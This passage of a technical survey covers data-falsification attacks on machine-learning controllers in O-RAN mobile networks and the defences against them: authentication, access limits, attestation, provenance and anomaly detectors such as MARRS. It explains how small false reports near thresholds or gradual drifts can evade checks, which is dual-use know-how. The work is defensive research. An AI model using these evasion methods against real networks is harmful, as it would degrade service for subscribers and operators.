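The experiment used a commercial emulator, run for three hours with 50 UEs and three base stations. Every second, the emulator recorded each UE's throughput, resource blocks used and packets sent, for both the uplink and the downlink. For randomly chosen UEs and periods, the real figures were replaced with random values from a similar distribution whose averages and spread had been multiplied by 1.2 to 1.5.

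No xApp acted on these values, so the experiment did not measure damage. The paper's headline figures of 62% to 99% are the rates at which a detector recognised the false records. Its estimates of damage are the judgements of Alimohammadi and colleagues, who considered six uses of the near-real-time RIC:

- They rated the severity as high for traffic steering, where false figures could cause many wrong handovers, and for energy saving, where they could leave an area without coverage.
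- They rated it as moderate for allocating resources, meeting slice guarantees and controlling large antenna arrays, because the main effect would be poorer service.
- They rated it as low for analytics that help applications such as virtual reality adjust to the network, because only users of those applications would notice.

These ratings are reasonable for ordinary mobile service, but the experiment does not test them. For example, the high rating for energy saving assumes that the controller switches off cells people need, but the emulated attack mostly overstated activity, which would more likely keep cells on and waste electricity.

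### Phones that falsify their channel reports

A phone has less influence than a cell, but one person can control several phones. *FGGM* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2025) simulated a many-antenna base station that can serve several users on the same resource block. A learned scheduler chooses which users to group together, based partly on their channel state information. Attackers supply false channel data so that the scheduler selects a victim less often.

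A single attacker reduced the victim's throughput by up to 9.5%. When half of all users were attackers, the reduction reached 70%. The attackers had the trained scheduler, which few phone owners could get, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. But they did not know the victim's channel, and one set of false values was enough for the whole attack. They could also attack the radio signal itself by altering the reference signals the base station uses to measure the channel.

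*False-CSI Attacks in Power-Domain NOMA for 6G* (2026) argues that the damage from a false report depends on how many later decisions use it, as well as on the size of the error. Adding up the errors would therefore be a poor way to estimate the harm. In NOMA, several users share the same frequency and time at different power levels. In a crowded cell, one false channel report can change which users the base station groups together, how it shares out resource blocks and which phones have to separate the overlapping signals. As a result, many small false reports may do more damage than one obvious outlier.

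### Comparing the experiments

| Study and target | Attacker's position | Write access to shared data | Knowledge of the model | Equipment | Furthest effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiejina and colleagues: interference xApp | Malicious xApp | Needed | Complete | Real radios in a laboratory | Throughput and block errors |
| Gajjar and colleagues: interference xApp | Malicious xApp | Needed | Inputs and outputs only | Real radios in a laboratory | Throughput and block errors |
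| Gajjar and colleagues: power-saving rApp | Malicious rApp | Needed | Inputs and outputs only | Commercial emulator | Throughput |
| *Rogue Cell*: traffic-steering xApp | Dishonest cell | Not needed | Can observe how many UEs it receives | Simulated radio network, real controller software | UEs per cell |
| Alimohammadi and colleagues: no application run | E2 path or compromised unit | Not needed | None, since the changes were random | Commercial emulator | None |
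| Le and colleagues: scheduler | Dishonest phones | Not needed | Complete | Simulation | Victim's throughput |

Only the two interference experiments sent signals between real radios, both in a small laboratory network. They also required the most access, because the attacker had to get an application into the controller and obtain permission to change other applications' data. An operator that gives third-party xApps read-only access to KPMs would block both attacks in the form tested.

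Read-only access would not stop a cell or phone from reporting false figures, because those reports enter by the normal route. These experiments measured the effects of such attacks only in simulated radio networks. An operator that shares its network with others therefore has weaker evidence about the attack it has most reason to expect.

The effect sizes in the table are not comparable. A fall in accuracy from 98% to 0% is not necessarily worse for users than a 9.5% loss of throughput, because accuracy measures the model's performance and throughput measures what a user receives.

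### Small errors near a threshold

A false report changes a threshold decision only if it moves the reported value to the other side of the threshold. If a cell's true load is *x* and the threshold is *T*, the error must be in the direction of the threshold and larger than the margin |*x* − *T*|. Even a large error has no effect on the decision if it is smaller than this margin.

Suppose a small cell may sleep only if it and its neighbour are each using less than half their resource blocks. If the cell is 90% full and reports 60%, the error is 30 percentage points, but the cell stays on and its users are unaffected. If the cell is 52% full, its neighbour is 55% full, and both report 49%, the errors are only 3 and 6 points, but the cell goes to sleep and its users move to the neighbour. If the two cells are the same size, the neighbour then needs 107% of its capacity.

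The same applies to a neural network, although its margin is harder to see. Suppose the model of Reiss and colleagues, whose threshold is about 0.2, receives correct readings and gives a probability of 0.21 that a cell must stay on. Suppose also that a one-point drop in any of the ten load readings lowers this probability by 0.002. If all ten readings are one point too low, the probability falls to 0.19 and the cell sleeps. If the correct readings had given 0.9, the cell would stay on despite the same errors.

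The effect can also outlast the false report. If the wake-up rule depends only on the coverage cell's load, one slightly low reading at the wrong moment can keep a capacity cell off long after its reports have become accurate again.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a related problem in runtime assurance, where a monitor watches the network and hands control from the learned model to a simple, verified controller when the network gets close to an unsafe state. The monitor only needs to determine which side of the safety boundary the network is on. Al-Eryani proves that, when measurements are free of noise, such a monitor can withstand an attacker who controls *q* of its measurement channels if and only if, after any 2*q* channels are removed, the rest still determine the safety-relevant quantity.

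The number of false channels the monitor can tolerate therefore depends on what it has to decide. In Al-Eryani's example network, it can tolerate one if it has to work out the full state of the network, two if it only has to recognise an outage in each cell, and three if it only has to judge the total load. With more false channels than that, an attacker can make a safe network and an unsafe one produce identical measurements, and no detector that relies on those measurements can tell them apart.

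Al-Eryani also points out that an attacker can sometimes create the condition a phone reports. For instance, a group of phones could download large files to keep a cell above its sleep threshold, and every load report would be true. A damage test that only edits numbers in a database would miss such an attack.

An operator can estimate its exposure to small errors by shifting a month of its true load reports by one, two and five percentage points, replaying them through the sleep model, and counting how many decisions change. It then needs to simulate the effect on users' service only for those decisions. The count will show which cells spend their busy hours close to a threshold, and whose reports therefore most need checking. A monthly average would understate the risk because an attacker can wait for a moment when the margin is small.

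## Authenticating sources and protecting data in transit and storage

Once an operator has found which cells are close to a threshold, it can start protecting their reports with ordinary security controls. These controls verify who sent a report, detect changes made in transit, limit who can write to the database that stores it, and record what happened to it before a model learned from it. *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025), published by the European standards body ETSI, sets rules for each O-RAN component and interface. It republishes version 9.1 of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's specification, which had reached version 15 by July 2026, so some details may have changed.

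### Identifying the source

Network equipment proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches for the link between a name and a cryptographic key. A base station component usually arrives with its manufacturer's certificate and later obtains one from the operator. In a single-vendor network, the vendor's network manager typically handles these certificates. An O-RAN operator has to manage certificates from several vendors, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE found in a 2025 poll that operators wanted common requirements for doing so. Managing certificates includes revoking them, because someone who steals a cell's key can send reports in the cell's name until its certificate is revoked.

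An xApp gets its identity when it registers with the near-real-time RIC. ETSI describes the procedure:

1. The operator's provisioning system gives the xApp the RIC's address, the certificate of the authority it should trust, and a temporary credential.
2. The xApp opens an encrypted connection to the RIC and generates a private key with a matching public key.
3. It sends the RIC the credential and the public key, and proves that it holds the private key.
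4. The RIC assigns the xApp a random identifier, and the operator's certificate authority issues a certificate that contains it.

The xApp presents this certificate whenever it asks for data, so the RIC can tie each request to one installed copy of one application.

A phone proves its identity with a secret key stored on its SIM and in the core network. The base station often doesn't pass that identity on. KPMs usually combine readings from many phones, so an authenticated report on the E2 interface identifies the component that sent the combined value, but not the phones that supplied the readings.

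Some of a phone's reports also lack protection over the air. The phone sends its measurements of neighbouring cells in signalling messages that it and the base station protect against changes. But it sends its frequent channel quality reports, which the scheduler uses, at a lower level of the radio protocol that has no cryptographic check to detect changes.

### Detecting changed and repeated reports

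A message authentication code is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ.

Suppose a base station and the RIC share two secret numbers, 37 and 58. To compute the tag for a load report, the base station multiplies the load by 37, adds 58, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. For a cell that is 92% full, this gives:

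(37 × 92 + 58) mod 101 = 28

The base station reports a load of 92 with the tag 28. An attacker on the link changes the 92 to 12, hoping to get the cell switched off. The correct tag for 12 is 98, so the RIC rejects the report. An attacker who has seen only one load and its tag can only guess the new tag, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. The base station and the RIC must change their secret numbers after each report, because an attacker could work out those numbers from two different loads and their tags. IPsec and TLS, the protocols that protect most O-RAN interfaces, typically derive fresh secret values from a longer key and use 128-bit tags, which make a lucky guess practically impossible.

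A correct tag does not prove that a report is recent. The attacker could record a genuine report of 4% load at 3 a.m. and send it again at 6 p.m. Both protocols prevent such replays by numbering the messages and including each message's number in the tag calculation. The RIC would discard the old report because it had already accepted a message with that number.

A tag also does not prove which side wrote the message, since both have the key. An auditor who later finds a stored record that gives the load at 6 p.m. as 12% cannot rule out that an insider with access to the RIC's key changed the figure and computed a matching tag. A digital signature avoids this problem. The base station signs the report with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The insider could still delete the record, but could not change it without invalidating the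 signature.

IPsec and TLS generally use signatures only to set up a connection and then protect the data with authentication tags. The receiver checks the tags and removes them, so a load figure reaches the RIC's database with no cryptographic evidence of its origin unless the base station signed the report separately.

Large quantum computers could eventually break the digital signatures now in common use. The O-RAN ALLIANCE wants TLS 1.3 on its interfaces partly because it supports quantum-resistant algorithms. Ericsson warns that these algorithms need larger keys and more computation, which may strain base stations and phones.

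### O-RAN's protections by interface

The table follows the O-RAN ALLIANCE's list from February 2026. OAuth is a system of access tokens, and NACM is a set of rules on who may read or change equipment settings.

| Interface | What it carries | Protection on the link | Control of permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 | Measurements to the near-real-time RIC, commands back | IPsec | None listed |
| A1 | Policies and enrichment information | TLS | OAuth |
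| O1 | Performance counters, alarms and settings | TLS | NACM |
| O2 | Management of the cloud servers | TLS | OAuth |
| R1 | Data and services for rApps | TLS | OAuth |
| Y1 | Analytics from the near-real-time RIC to other systems | TLS | OAuth |
| Radio unit: management | Settings and software | TLS or SSH | NACM, 802.1X |
| Radio unit: control | Scheduling instructions | MACsec, optional | 802.1X |
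| Radio unit: user data | I/Q samples | PDCP for the traffic inside; MACsec, optional | 802.1X |
| Radio unit: timing | Clock signals | MACsec, optional | 802.1X |

Most of ETSI's rules require an interface to "support" a protection, which means the vendor has to build it in but the operator still has to switch it on. An operator should therefore test the live link rather than rely on the vendor's statement of compliance. The 2025 edition is inconsistent about R1. One rule requires the interface to support TLS, while another makes it optional for the platform at one end.

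The missing entry for E2 matters because IPsec proves only which component is at the other end of the connection. The RIC needs a separate rule about which cells that component may report on. Otherwise a compromised distributed unit might be able to report false loads for its neighbours' cells as well as its own.

### What the optional protections leave open

MACsec encrypts and authenticates every Ethernet frame between two devices on the same cable or fibre. On the link between the distributed unit and the radio unit, it is optional for everything except management traffic, which already has TLS or SSH. Without MACsec, someone who can reach the link has several opportunities:

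- **Control:** The attacker can pose as the distributed unit and send scheduling instructions. ETSI warns that this could stop the radio unit from processing users' traffic and cause a temporary loss of service. Models would then receive accurate measurements of a fault that the attacker had caused.
- **User data:** PDCP, a layer of the radio protocol, can protect subscribers' traffic and signalling between the phone and the central unit. It does not protect the I/Q samples that carry them. An attacker could alter the samples that a model uses to recognise interference.
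- **Timing:** The attacker can pose as the master clock, which would disturb transmissions and could put the wrong times on measurements. The 2025 edition did not require any particular method of authenticating timing messages. By July 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE had added details of an authentication field for them.

802.1X requires a device to present a certificate before a network port carries its ordinary traffic. It was also optional in the 2025 edition, although the ALLIANCE intended to make it mandatory after further study. Without it, an intruder could plug a device into an unguarded port. With 802.1X but not MACsec, the port checks the device once but doesn't check each frame, so someone who later inserts equipment into the cable could still add false frames.

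The risk depends on where the distributed unit is. At the cell site, the cable may run only a few metres up the mast, but from a data centre the link may cross several switches and kilometres of fibre, which makes MACsec more valuable. An operator that buys MACsec can now test it more thoroughly, because the ALLIANCE's July 2026 test specification greatly expanded the checks on replay protection, integrity and key management.

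The cloud servers have a separate clock for the time of day. ETSI requires them to set this clock only from an authenticated server, which makes it harder to falsify the timestamps on a load predictor's data.

### Limiting who can write to shared data

Once a report reaches the near-real-time RIC, other xApps can read it from a shared database. ETSI requires the RIC to authenticate each xApp that registers to use this database and to allow only authorised access. Its guideline is least privilege, meaning that an xApp should have the permissions it needs and no more. The RIC platform has to define those permissions. For a version of the sleep loop that runs entirely on the near-real-time RIC, they might look like this:

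| Data | Who may write it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cell load | The RIC's own E2 software | Load predictor, sleep xApp |
| Phones' signal readings | The RIC's own E2 software | Sleep xApp, handover xApp |
| Load forecast | Load predictor | Sleep xApp |
| Sleep decision | Sleep xApp | Handover xApp |

A malicious xApp with another job, such as detecting interference, could not change the reported load or read the sleep decisions. Blocking access to the decisions is useful because the attacker in the experiments of Gajjar and colleagues trained a substitute model on the victim's inputs and outputs. A malicious load predictor could still write false forecasts, since it needs write permission to do its job.

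The operator can also restrict an xApp to certain base stations, so a compromised xApp in one district cannot request data from the rest of the network.

ETSI's default settings for O1 let users read a component's configuration but not change it. An attacker with a stolen account might therefore be able to look up the sleep threshold if the base station stores it as a setting. Operators with fixed thresholds should consider restricting read access as well.

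### Checking which software is running

A certificate shows that a component holds the right key. If an intruder has replaced the software in a distributed unit, the unit may still hold that key and send authenticated reports. Remote attestation can expose the replacement by giving the operator evidence of which software the unit has loaded.

Remote attestation usually starts when the machine is switched on. Each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before starting it, and a protected chip records the hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. To request evidence, a checking server sends a random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. The random number prevents an intruder who has replaced the software from replaying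 an answer recorded before the replacement.

ETSI requires O-RAN's cloud platform to support this chain from the hardware up to the applications. It allows a software-based substitute where a protected chip is not feasible, but an intruder who controls the machine might be able to falsify the evidence this substitute produces. ETSI only recommends the remote service that collects and checks the results, and also only recommends extending it to xApps and rApps. An operator could therefore meet the mandatory rules without a central server that detects altered software.

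Attestation has limits even with a protected chip. It normally records software as it loads, so it can miss an attack that changes a program already in memory. Authentic software that has a harmful setting can also pass. The rules cover cloud servers and the applications on them, so they do not help the operator check a subscriber's modem.

### Protecting stored data and recording its history

Training archives need protection for longer than live reports because an intruder has months to change them. ETSI requires the cloud platform to protect the integrity and confidentiality of sensitive data in storage. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes keys, passwords, personal information and configuration data, but not measurements or training labels. An operator should therefore explicitly classify its training archive as sensitive.

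Disk encryption protects the archive from someone who steals the disk, but not from an insider with database access, because the database decrypts the records for every authorised user. A chain of hashes can expose the insider's changes. For the month of data that Reiss and colleagues used, which comes to about 200,000 rows, the operator could compute one hash at the end of each day from that day's rows and the previous day's hash. Changing a row from the third day would then alter the hash for that day and every later one. If another department keeps a signed copy of the daily hashes, the insider cannot hide the change by recomputing them.

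This protects only what has already entered the archive. The insider could still falsify the labels when first calculating them. The operator therefore needs to record each later step too, which is the purpose of provenance. For the sleep model, a provenance record would include:

- the hashes of the load data and the source of each part
- the version of the program that calculated the labels, and who ran it
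- the training code and its settings
- the hash of the finished model

The person or system responsible for each step signs that step's entry. If a base station turns out to have been compromised, the operator can find every model trained on reports the station sent after the intrusion.

ETSI already requires a similar record for software. An application's supplier signs the package and each file in it, and the operator's management platform verifies the signatures. The operator tests the package for known vulnerabilities and adds its own signature, and a log lists the changes between versions. If an xApp includes a trained model, these signatures show that nobody has replaced the model since the supplier signed it, but not which data the supplier used to train it.

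Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025), in *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, criticise an earlier survey for omitting this part of procurement. They want buyers to be able to check models whose workings they cannot inspect, using training details, benchmark data sets and reproducible builds. Training details would help an operator most if a supplier's data later turned out to be false, because the operator could then identify which of its purchased models were affected.

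### Training data from phones

Models that run on phones may need training data from many phones. 3GPP's *Study on Security for Core Network Enhanced Support for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (TR 33.785, November 2025 draft) examined a standard way to collect it. Phones would send measurements to a collection function in the core network. The operator could then pass them to an outside server, such as one that trains models for a phone maker.

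According to the draft, tampering in transit could reduce the quality of the training data. It proposes that the network support authentication and authorisation before a phone sends anything, then keep the data confidential and protect it against changes and replays. It also proposes mutual authentication and similar protection for the link to the external server.

Six of the draft's 11 candidate solutions concern the phone's connection. In one, the network sends the phone a key inside signalling it already protects, and the phone uses the key to open a TLS connection to the collection function. Another derives the key from credentials the phone and network already share. Either would keep out anyone without a valid subscription. Neither would detect an authorised phone that sends false measurements, a threat the draft does not list.

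3GPP stopped the work before any of these proposals became a requirement. One of its main groups develops the radio standards, and another is responsible for the core network and security, according to *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (2025). In December, the core network and security group recommended halting studies of data collection from phones for Release 20, according to 3GPP's *Reply LS on AI/ML UE sided data collection* (2025). The radio group's reason for the halt was to avoid doing the same work for 5G and 6G in parallel, according to 3GPP's *(DRAFT) Reply LS on AI/ML UE sided data collection* (2025). 3GPP's *Discussion on management support for Two-sided AIML Model training* confirms that the radio group would not write standards for this data collection in Release 20.

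The security working group considered the consequences in February 2026. 3GPP's *Add conclusions for Key Issues #1 and #2* (2026), a proposal from the technology company InterDigital, would close both key issues in the draft without standards work, because the 5G architecture would no longer include the data collection they concerned. 3GPP's *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2026), a draft cover sheet from the same meeting, presents version 1.0.0 of the report for approval and lists no outstanding issues.

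Release 20 will therefore not standardise this route or its protection. Phone and chip makers can still collect training data through their own software and servers, with whatever security they choose. 3GPP (2026) also recorded no consensus among companies on user consent when phones collect data to train models on the network side.

### Data for the core network's analytics

The rules are more settled for the NWDAF, the core network's analytics function. 3GPP's *TR 22.850* (2025) lists a Release 18 work item on the security of network automation. The requirements are in TS 33.501, 3GPP's security architecture for 5G.

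Core functions use certificates and TLS to authenticate each other and protect their messages, so the NWDAF can confirm which function it is connected to. To get data from another function, the NWDAF first obtains an access token from the Network Repository Function, the core's directory of functions and services. The function holding the data checks the token before supplying anything, which protects the data from unauthorised readers.

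Data may also pass through a Data Collection Coordination Function, which collects an item once and distributes it to every function that needs it. The directory then checks both the coordinator and the function that originally asked for the data. TLS protects data only while it travels over each connection, so an intruder in the coordinator could change a load figure and send it on over a valid connection. The NWDAF could detect the change if the original source had signed the figure, or if it could compare the figure with one received by another route.

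### False reports from authorised sources

None of these controls stops a false report sent by an authorised source. In the *Rogue Cell* experiment, IPsec would have protected the malicious cell's false KPMs on their way to the RIC, and a signature would have proved only that the cell had sent them. Format and range rules would not catch the false figures either if they were plausible.

Attestation helps if an intruder has changed the cell's software. It is less useful against a selfish owner in a shared network, who may decide which software versions count as approved.

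In a March 2026 paper, Ericsson and the US operator AT&T argue for starting with conventional controls. They call strong access and monitoring controls "the best first lines of defense" while the industry develops protections specific to AI. They cite Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that reached several operators' networks, and note that skilled intruders move through a network by exploiting software flaws and configuration errors. Fixing those weaknesses protects every model, whatever algorithm it uses. The companies also accept that AI will need its own controls and that AI security is at an early stage. One of the paper's writers co-chairs the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group, so the confidence in the standard protections comes partly from an insider.

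Katsis and colleagues accept encryption and mutual authentication as a baseline, but object that 3GPP and O-RAN mostly secure individual components and have no way to adjust trust as conditions change. A network with many suppliers needs closer vetting of xApps, rApps and models, and more precise limits on what each may do. They propose policies based on a device's condition and behaviour as well as its identity. Under such a policy, the RIC might stop acting on a cell's reports after the cell failed attestation, even though its certificate was still valid.

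Both sides favour zero-trust architecture, in which each request for access is checked because intruders may already be inside the network. In July 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE announced that its specifications had reached "Initial", the second of four levels in a US government model of zero-trust maturity. In the same update, it ruled contextual information beyond identity outside the specifications' scope. Such information makes up much of what Katsis and colleagues want access decisions to use, so an operator would have to add it separately.

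The earlier ranking of the sleep loop's inputs supports Ericsson's order of work, because conventional controls address two of the three high-risk cases, the malicious xApp and the insider. They do not address the third, false throughput figures used for retraining, because phones and cells are authorised to send those figures. The operator has to compare the figures with other evidence.

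## Checking reports before a model acts on them

The simplest check is whether the values in a report are possible, which requires only the report itself. For example, a cell cannot use 140% of its resource blocks. For the most complex check, an operator can train a second model to recognise normal traffic and flag reports that differ from it. The simple checks take a fraction of a millisecond, so it makes sense to run them first.

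Suppose an intruder in a base station wants a busy cell switched off. The cell is using 92% of its resource blocks to send 700 Mbps to 60 phones. With every block in use and perfect radio conditions, it could send 1,000 Mbps.

### Five checks, from cheapest to dearest

A format check confirms that a message has the right fields and that each holds the right type of value. It rejects a report whose load field contains the word "low", but it accepts a load of 920, which is a valid number. The O-RAN ALLIANCE added validation of E2 inputs to its requirements for the near-real-time RIC in 2024, and it also requires components to keep working when they receive unexpected input. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-34473* (2024), an entry in a Spanish database of software flaws, describes a failure of this kind in near-real-time RIC software, which let an attacker register an unintended message type along with an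 xApp and disrupt other parts of the platform. Rejected messages are also worth recording, because they may come from someone probing the system. 3GPP (2025) lists malformed messages first among its use cases for security monitoring.

A range check compares each value with fixed limits. It rejects the load of 920 but accepts 12%, which is normal for a quiet cell. It would also miss the mix-up between kilobits and megabits described earlier, because the cell's 700 Mbps would reach the controller as 700 kilobits per second, which is possible for a nearly idle cell.

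A consistency check compares the fields of one report with each other. A cell that uses 12% of its blocks can send at most 120 Mbps, so a report of 12% load and 700 Mbps must be wrong. A unit mix-up that gives 700 kilobits per second at 92% load also fails the check, because 92% of the blocks would carry far more than that even in poor conditions. Phone counts must add up too, so a cell that had 58 phones, gained five and lost three must now report 60. An intruder who understands these relations can pass the check with false values that agree, such as 12% load, 90 Mbps and a matching number of phones.

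This check is weaker against overstated loads. Phones with poor reception need more blocks for the same amount of data, so a cell may really be using 90% of its blocks to send 100 Mbps. A selfish owner who overstates the load to keep a cell on can therefore falsify it by more without being caught than a saboteur who understates it to get the cell switched off.

The next check uses evidence that the intruder does not control. The core network is sending 700 Mbps to the cell's phones, which contradicts the reported 90 Mbps. Phones can also provide such evidence. 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System* describes how an operator can use phones' measurement reports to find false base stations, which imitate genuine ones to attract phones. The operator compares the cell identifiers and frequencies in the reports with its records of installed cells. 3GPP adds that reports from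 several phones can help filter out incorrect ones from a rogue phone, but does not specify how many phones must agree.

In the sleep loop, comparing reports from nearby phones would help detect a phone that falsely reports no neighbouring cell. If 11 phones close to it all receive the neighbour well, the controller has reason to doubt the twelfth, although that phone could be in a basement. The check fails if the dishonest phone is the only one on the cell, as might happen at 3 a.m. It also fails against a jammer, which makes honest phones report no neighbouring cell too. If one person controls most of the phones, agreement between them can mislead the controller, and the operator needs formal rules for combining the reports.

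When there is only one phone, comparing its reports with its recent ones can help. Suppose the phone has reported the neighbouring cell at −95 dBm for an hour and suddenly reports that it has disappeared, while the phone's own cell is as strong as before. This is suspicious, though not impossible. An attacker could avoid a sudden change by lowering the reported strength by 1 dB a minute, which would pass the sleep rule's −110 dBm limit after about 15 minutes. This check takes the most work because the operator has to store a history for each phone and cell and decide how much change is normal.

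The small errors described earlier, near a threshold, can pass all five checks. If a cell is 52% full and reports 49%, the figure is plausible, fits the cell's recent history and roughly matches the traffic in the core network.

### How a learned detector scores a report

Writing limits by hand for every cell takes a lot of work, because normal traffic beside a stadium looks nothing like normal traffic in a suburb. A learned detector works out what is normal from past data. One common design, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it:

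1. The operator collects readings from a period it believes was free of attacks, puts them on a common scale and cuts them into short windows, such as ten consecutive readings.
2. The autoencoder learns to reduce each window to a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. It has too little room to store every detail, so it becomes good at rebuilding common patterns and stays poor at rebuilding unusual ones.
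3. When a new window arrives, the detector rebuilds it and measures the error.
4. If the error reaches a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

A usual score is the mean squared error. For a window of *n* readings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, which the autoencoder rebuilds as *x̂*₁ to *x̂*ₙ, the score is:

*s* = [(*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *x̂*ₙ)²] / *n*

The detector raises an alarm if the score *s* is at least the threshold *T*. Suppose *T* is 0.01 and a window contains load readings of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91. The autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.89, 0.91 and 0.91, which gives a score of about 0.00007. If an intruder changes the last reading to 0.12, the autoencoder might produce 0.88, 0.90 and 0.85, because loads near 0.9 rarely fall that far within a second. The score rises to 0.18 and triggers the alarm. But if the readings are 0.52, 0.52 and a false 0.49, and the autoencoder returns 0.52, 0.52 and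 0.51, the score is only 0.00013 and the detector raises no alarm.

Many detectors for network data use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads values in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. LSTMs can serve as the encoder and decoder of an autoencoder. An LSTM can also classify windows of values directly as genuine or false, but then it needs labelled examples of both.

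An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector, would look for the most harmful values that score below *T*. A detection rate measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector is weak evidence of how well it would stop this attacker, who may get through every time with smaller changes. How much harm those smaller changes can do is therefore the important thing to measure.

### MARRS

MARRS, the detector in *Rogue Cell*, is designed for networks where any cell might send false reports. It uses 11 figures for each cell, including throughput, the number of phones, and the average and spread of the phones' signal strength.

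Each cell has two LSTM autoencoders. The first compresses a window of the cell's own readings. MARRS joins the result to the average of the other cells' compressed readings, and the second autoencoder tries to reconstruct the cell's original readings from the combination. The reconstruction error is the cell's score. A cell whose readings indicate little activity while its neighbours' readings suggest the whole district is busy should therefore get a high score, even if its report would look normal at another time.

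The researchers trained MARRS on 10,531 records from attack-free runs of their simulated network. In testing, it caught every false report (a recall of 100%), and 95.8% of its alarms were correct (its precision). Its accuracy was 99.2%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.978. An isolation forest, a standard method that looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest, also had a recall of 100%, but its precision was only 52.2%.

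*Rogue Cell* does not state how much of the test data was malicious, but its results imply that about 18% of the windows were. The detector had perfect recall, so all its mistakes were false alarms, which made up 0.8% of the windows, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. It therefore raised false alarms on about 1% of the genuine windows.

Some of the paper's other results do not fit this calculation. The figures for a simpler autoencoder imply that almost half of the windows were malicious, although the paper describes the test set as the same. The reported results for a version of MARRS with only the first stage are 91.7% accuracy, 93.2% precision and 100% recall, which is impossible because accuracy cannot be lower than precision when recall is 100%. The advantage of the second stage is therefore less certain than it appears.

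Choosing the threshold is also a problem for an operator. MARRS trains only on normal data, but the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score, which requires labelled examples of attacks. An operator without such examples would have to base the threshold on how many false alarms its staff can handle, which might lower recall.

The test did not include an attacker who adapts to the detector. The malicious cell altered its figures to raise the controller's forecast of the cell's service quality, but not to keep the MARRS score low. An attacker who wanted to do both could train a copy of the detector, but would need the other cells' readings to reproduce the second stage. Keeping those readings from rival operators in a shared network would make this attack harder.

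### A three-part defence for the near-real-time RIC

A detector like MARRS examines only measurements, but an attacker can also send harmful messages or alter an xApp. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues combine a module for each of these threats in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* (2025; published in a journal in January 2026). Each module has a mitigation unit that responds to alarms according to the operator's rules.

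The message inspector searches every incoming E2 message for known malicious patterns before the RIC decodes it. Its mitigation unit can drop the message, report it to an administrator or block the base station component that sent it. If a message contains several patterns, the unit carries out the actions for all of them. The researchers planted patterns from 100 known attacks, and the inspector found every one, as expected, because it already had those patterns. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could write a valid message that contains none of the known patterns.

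The KPM detector is an xApp that collects measurements, checks them and stores the ones that pass in a shared database for other xApps. It uses an LSTM to examine ten records at a time, each with a timestamp, a UE's identifier and six measurements of that UE's throughput, resource blocks and packets. Its mitigation unit drops every record the detector flags. The unit also reports moderate and large deviations to an administrator, and blocks the source of large ones.

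The attestation module checks whether somebody has changed an xApp while it is running. It resembles the remote attestation described earlier, except that the xApp hashes its own program in memory and the RIC compares the result with the hash of a trusted copy. If they differ, the mitigation unit always reports the incident and may withdraw the xApp's permissions or block it. The module detected all the code that the researchers injected. Each check after the first took about 0.67 ms per megabyte, so an operator could run one every few seconds. An attacker in control of the xApp might still defeat the module by keeping a clean copy of the program and hashing that instead.

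The researchers tested the KPM detector with 50 emulated UEs on three base stations. It recognised 98.0% to 99.4% of false records and wrongly flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of genuine ones. Three other types of neural network did about as well. The fastest took 0.05 ms per record, compared with 0.15 ms for the LSTM, but had more false alarms.

These results come from an easy test in several respects:

- The attack was the same random falsification as in *KPI Poisoning*. The researchers had also put such records into the data they used for training, so the detector had already encountered this type of attack.
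- The emulator did not model radio effects such as fading and interference. In a live network, these make genuine measurements more erratic and would probably cause more false alarms.
- The detector received each UE's identifier, so it could have learned the habits of 50 particular phones. A busy cell constantly gains phones it has no history for.

The detector was not tested against an adaptive attacker. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss slow, stealthy changes, especially if its training data does not cover the full range of normal operation. They suggest extending it to other attacks.

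The checks delayed measurements on their way to the xApp by about 7 ms with 50 UEs. With 500 UEs, the delay averaged 77 ms and stayed below 80 ms. Nearly all of it came from the KPM detector. A control loop that runs once a second can tolerate this delay, but one that must react within 10 ms cannot. The framework therefore lets operators give the fastest xApps direct access to unchecked reports, which leaves those xApps without this protection.

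The delay grew almost in proportion to the number of phones. If that trend continued, the test server would take a second to check about 6,500 phones. A controller for 500 cells with 50 phones each would have 25,000 to check, so it would need several servers, faster hardware or a smaller model.

The framework also assumes that the RIC platform is trustworthy and that any false measurements were already false when they arrived there. It therefore does not cover the malicious xApp in the experiments of Chiejina and Gajjar, which altered data in the shared database. If such an xApp has write access, it can change a record after the KPM detector has approved it. Attestation would not catch this either, because the xApp is running the program its dishonest supplier delivered. The operator still needs the access limits described earlier, so that only the KPM detector can write to the checked data.

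Automatic blocking is risky because an attacker on the E2 path who has obtained the keys could impersonate a healthy base station and send wildly wrong figures, which might lead the mitigation unit to cut that station off from the controller. In the tests of the message inspector and the KPM detector, messages were only dropped and senders were not blocked. Blocking senders would have ended the message inspector's experiment within seconds by stopping the flow of messages.

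### Why most alarms can be wrong

A detector that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if false reports are rare. Suppose an operator has 500 cells that each send one report a second, or 43.2 million a day. If 432 of those reports are false, or one in 100,000, a detector with 99% recall catches about 428. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine reports, it raises about 43,200 false alarms a day. Only about 1% of its alarms are correct, and staff receive a false alarm every two seconds on average.

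The general formula is:

share of alarms that are correct = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

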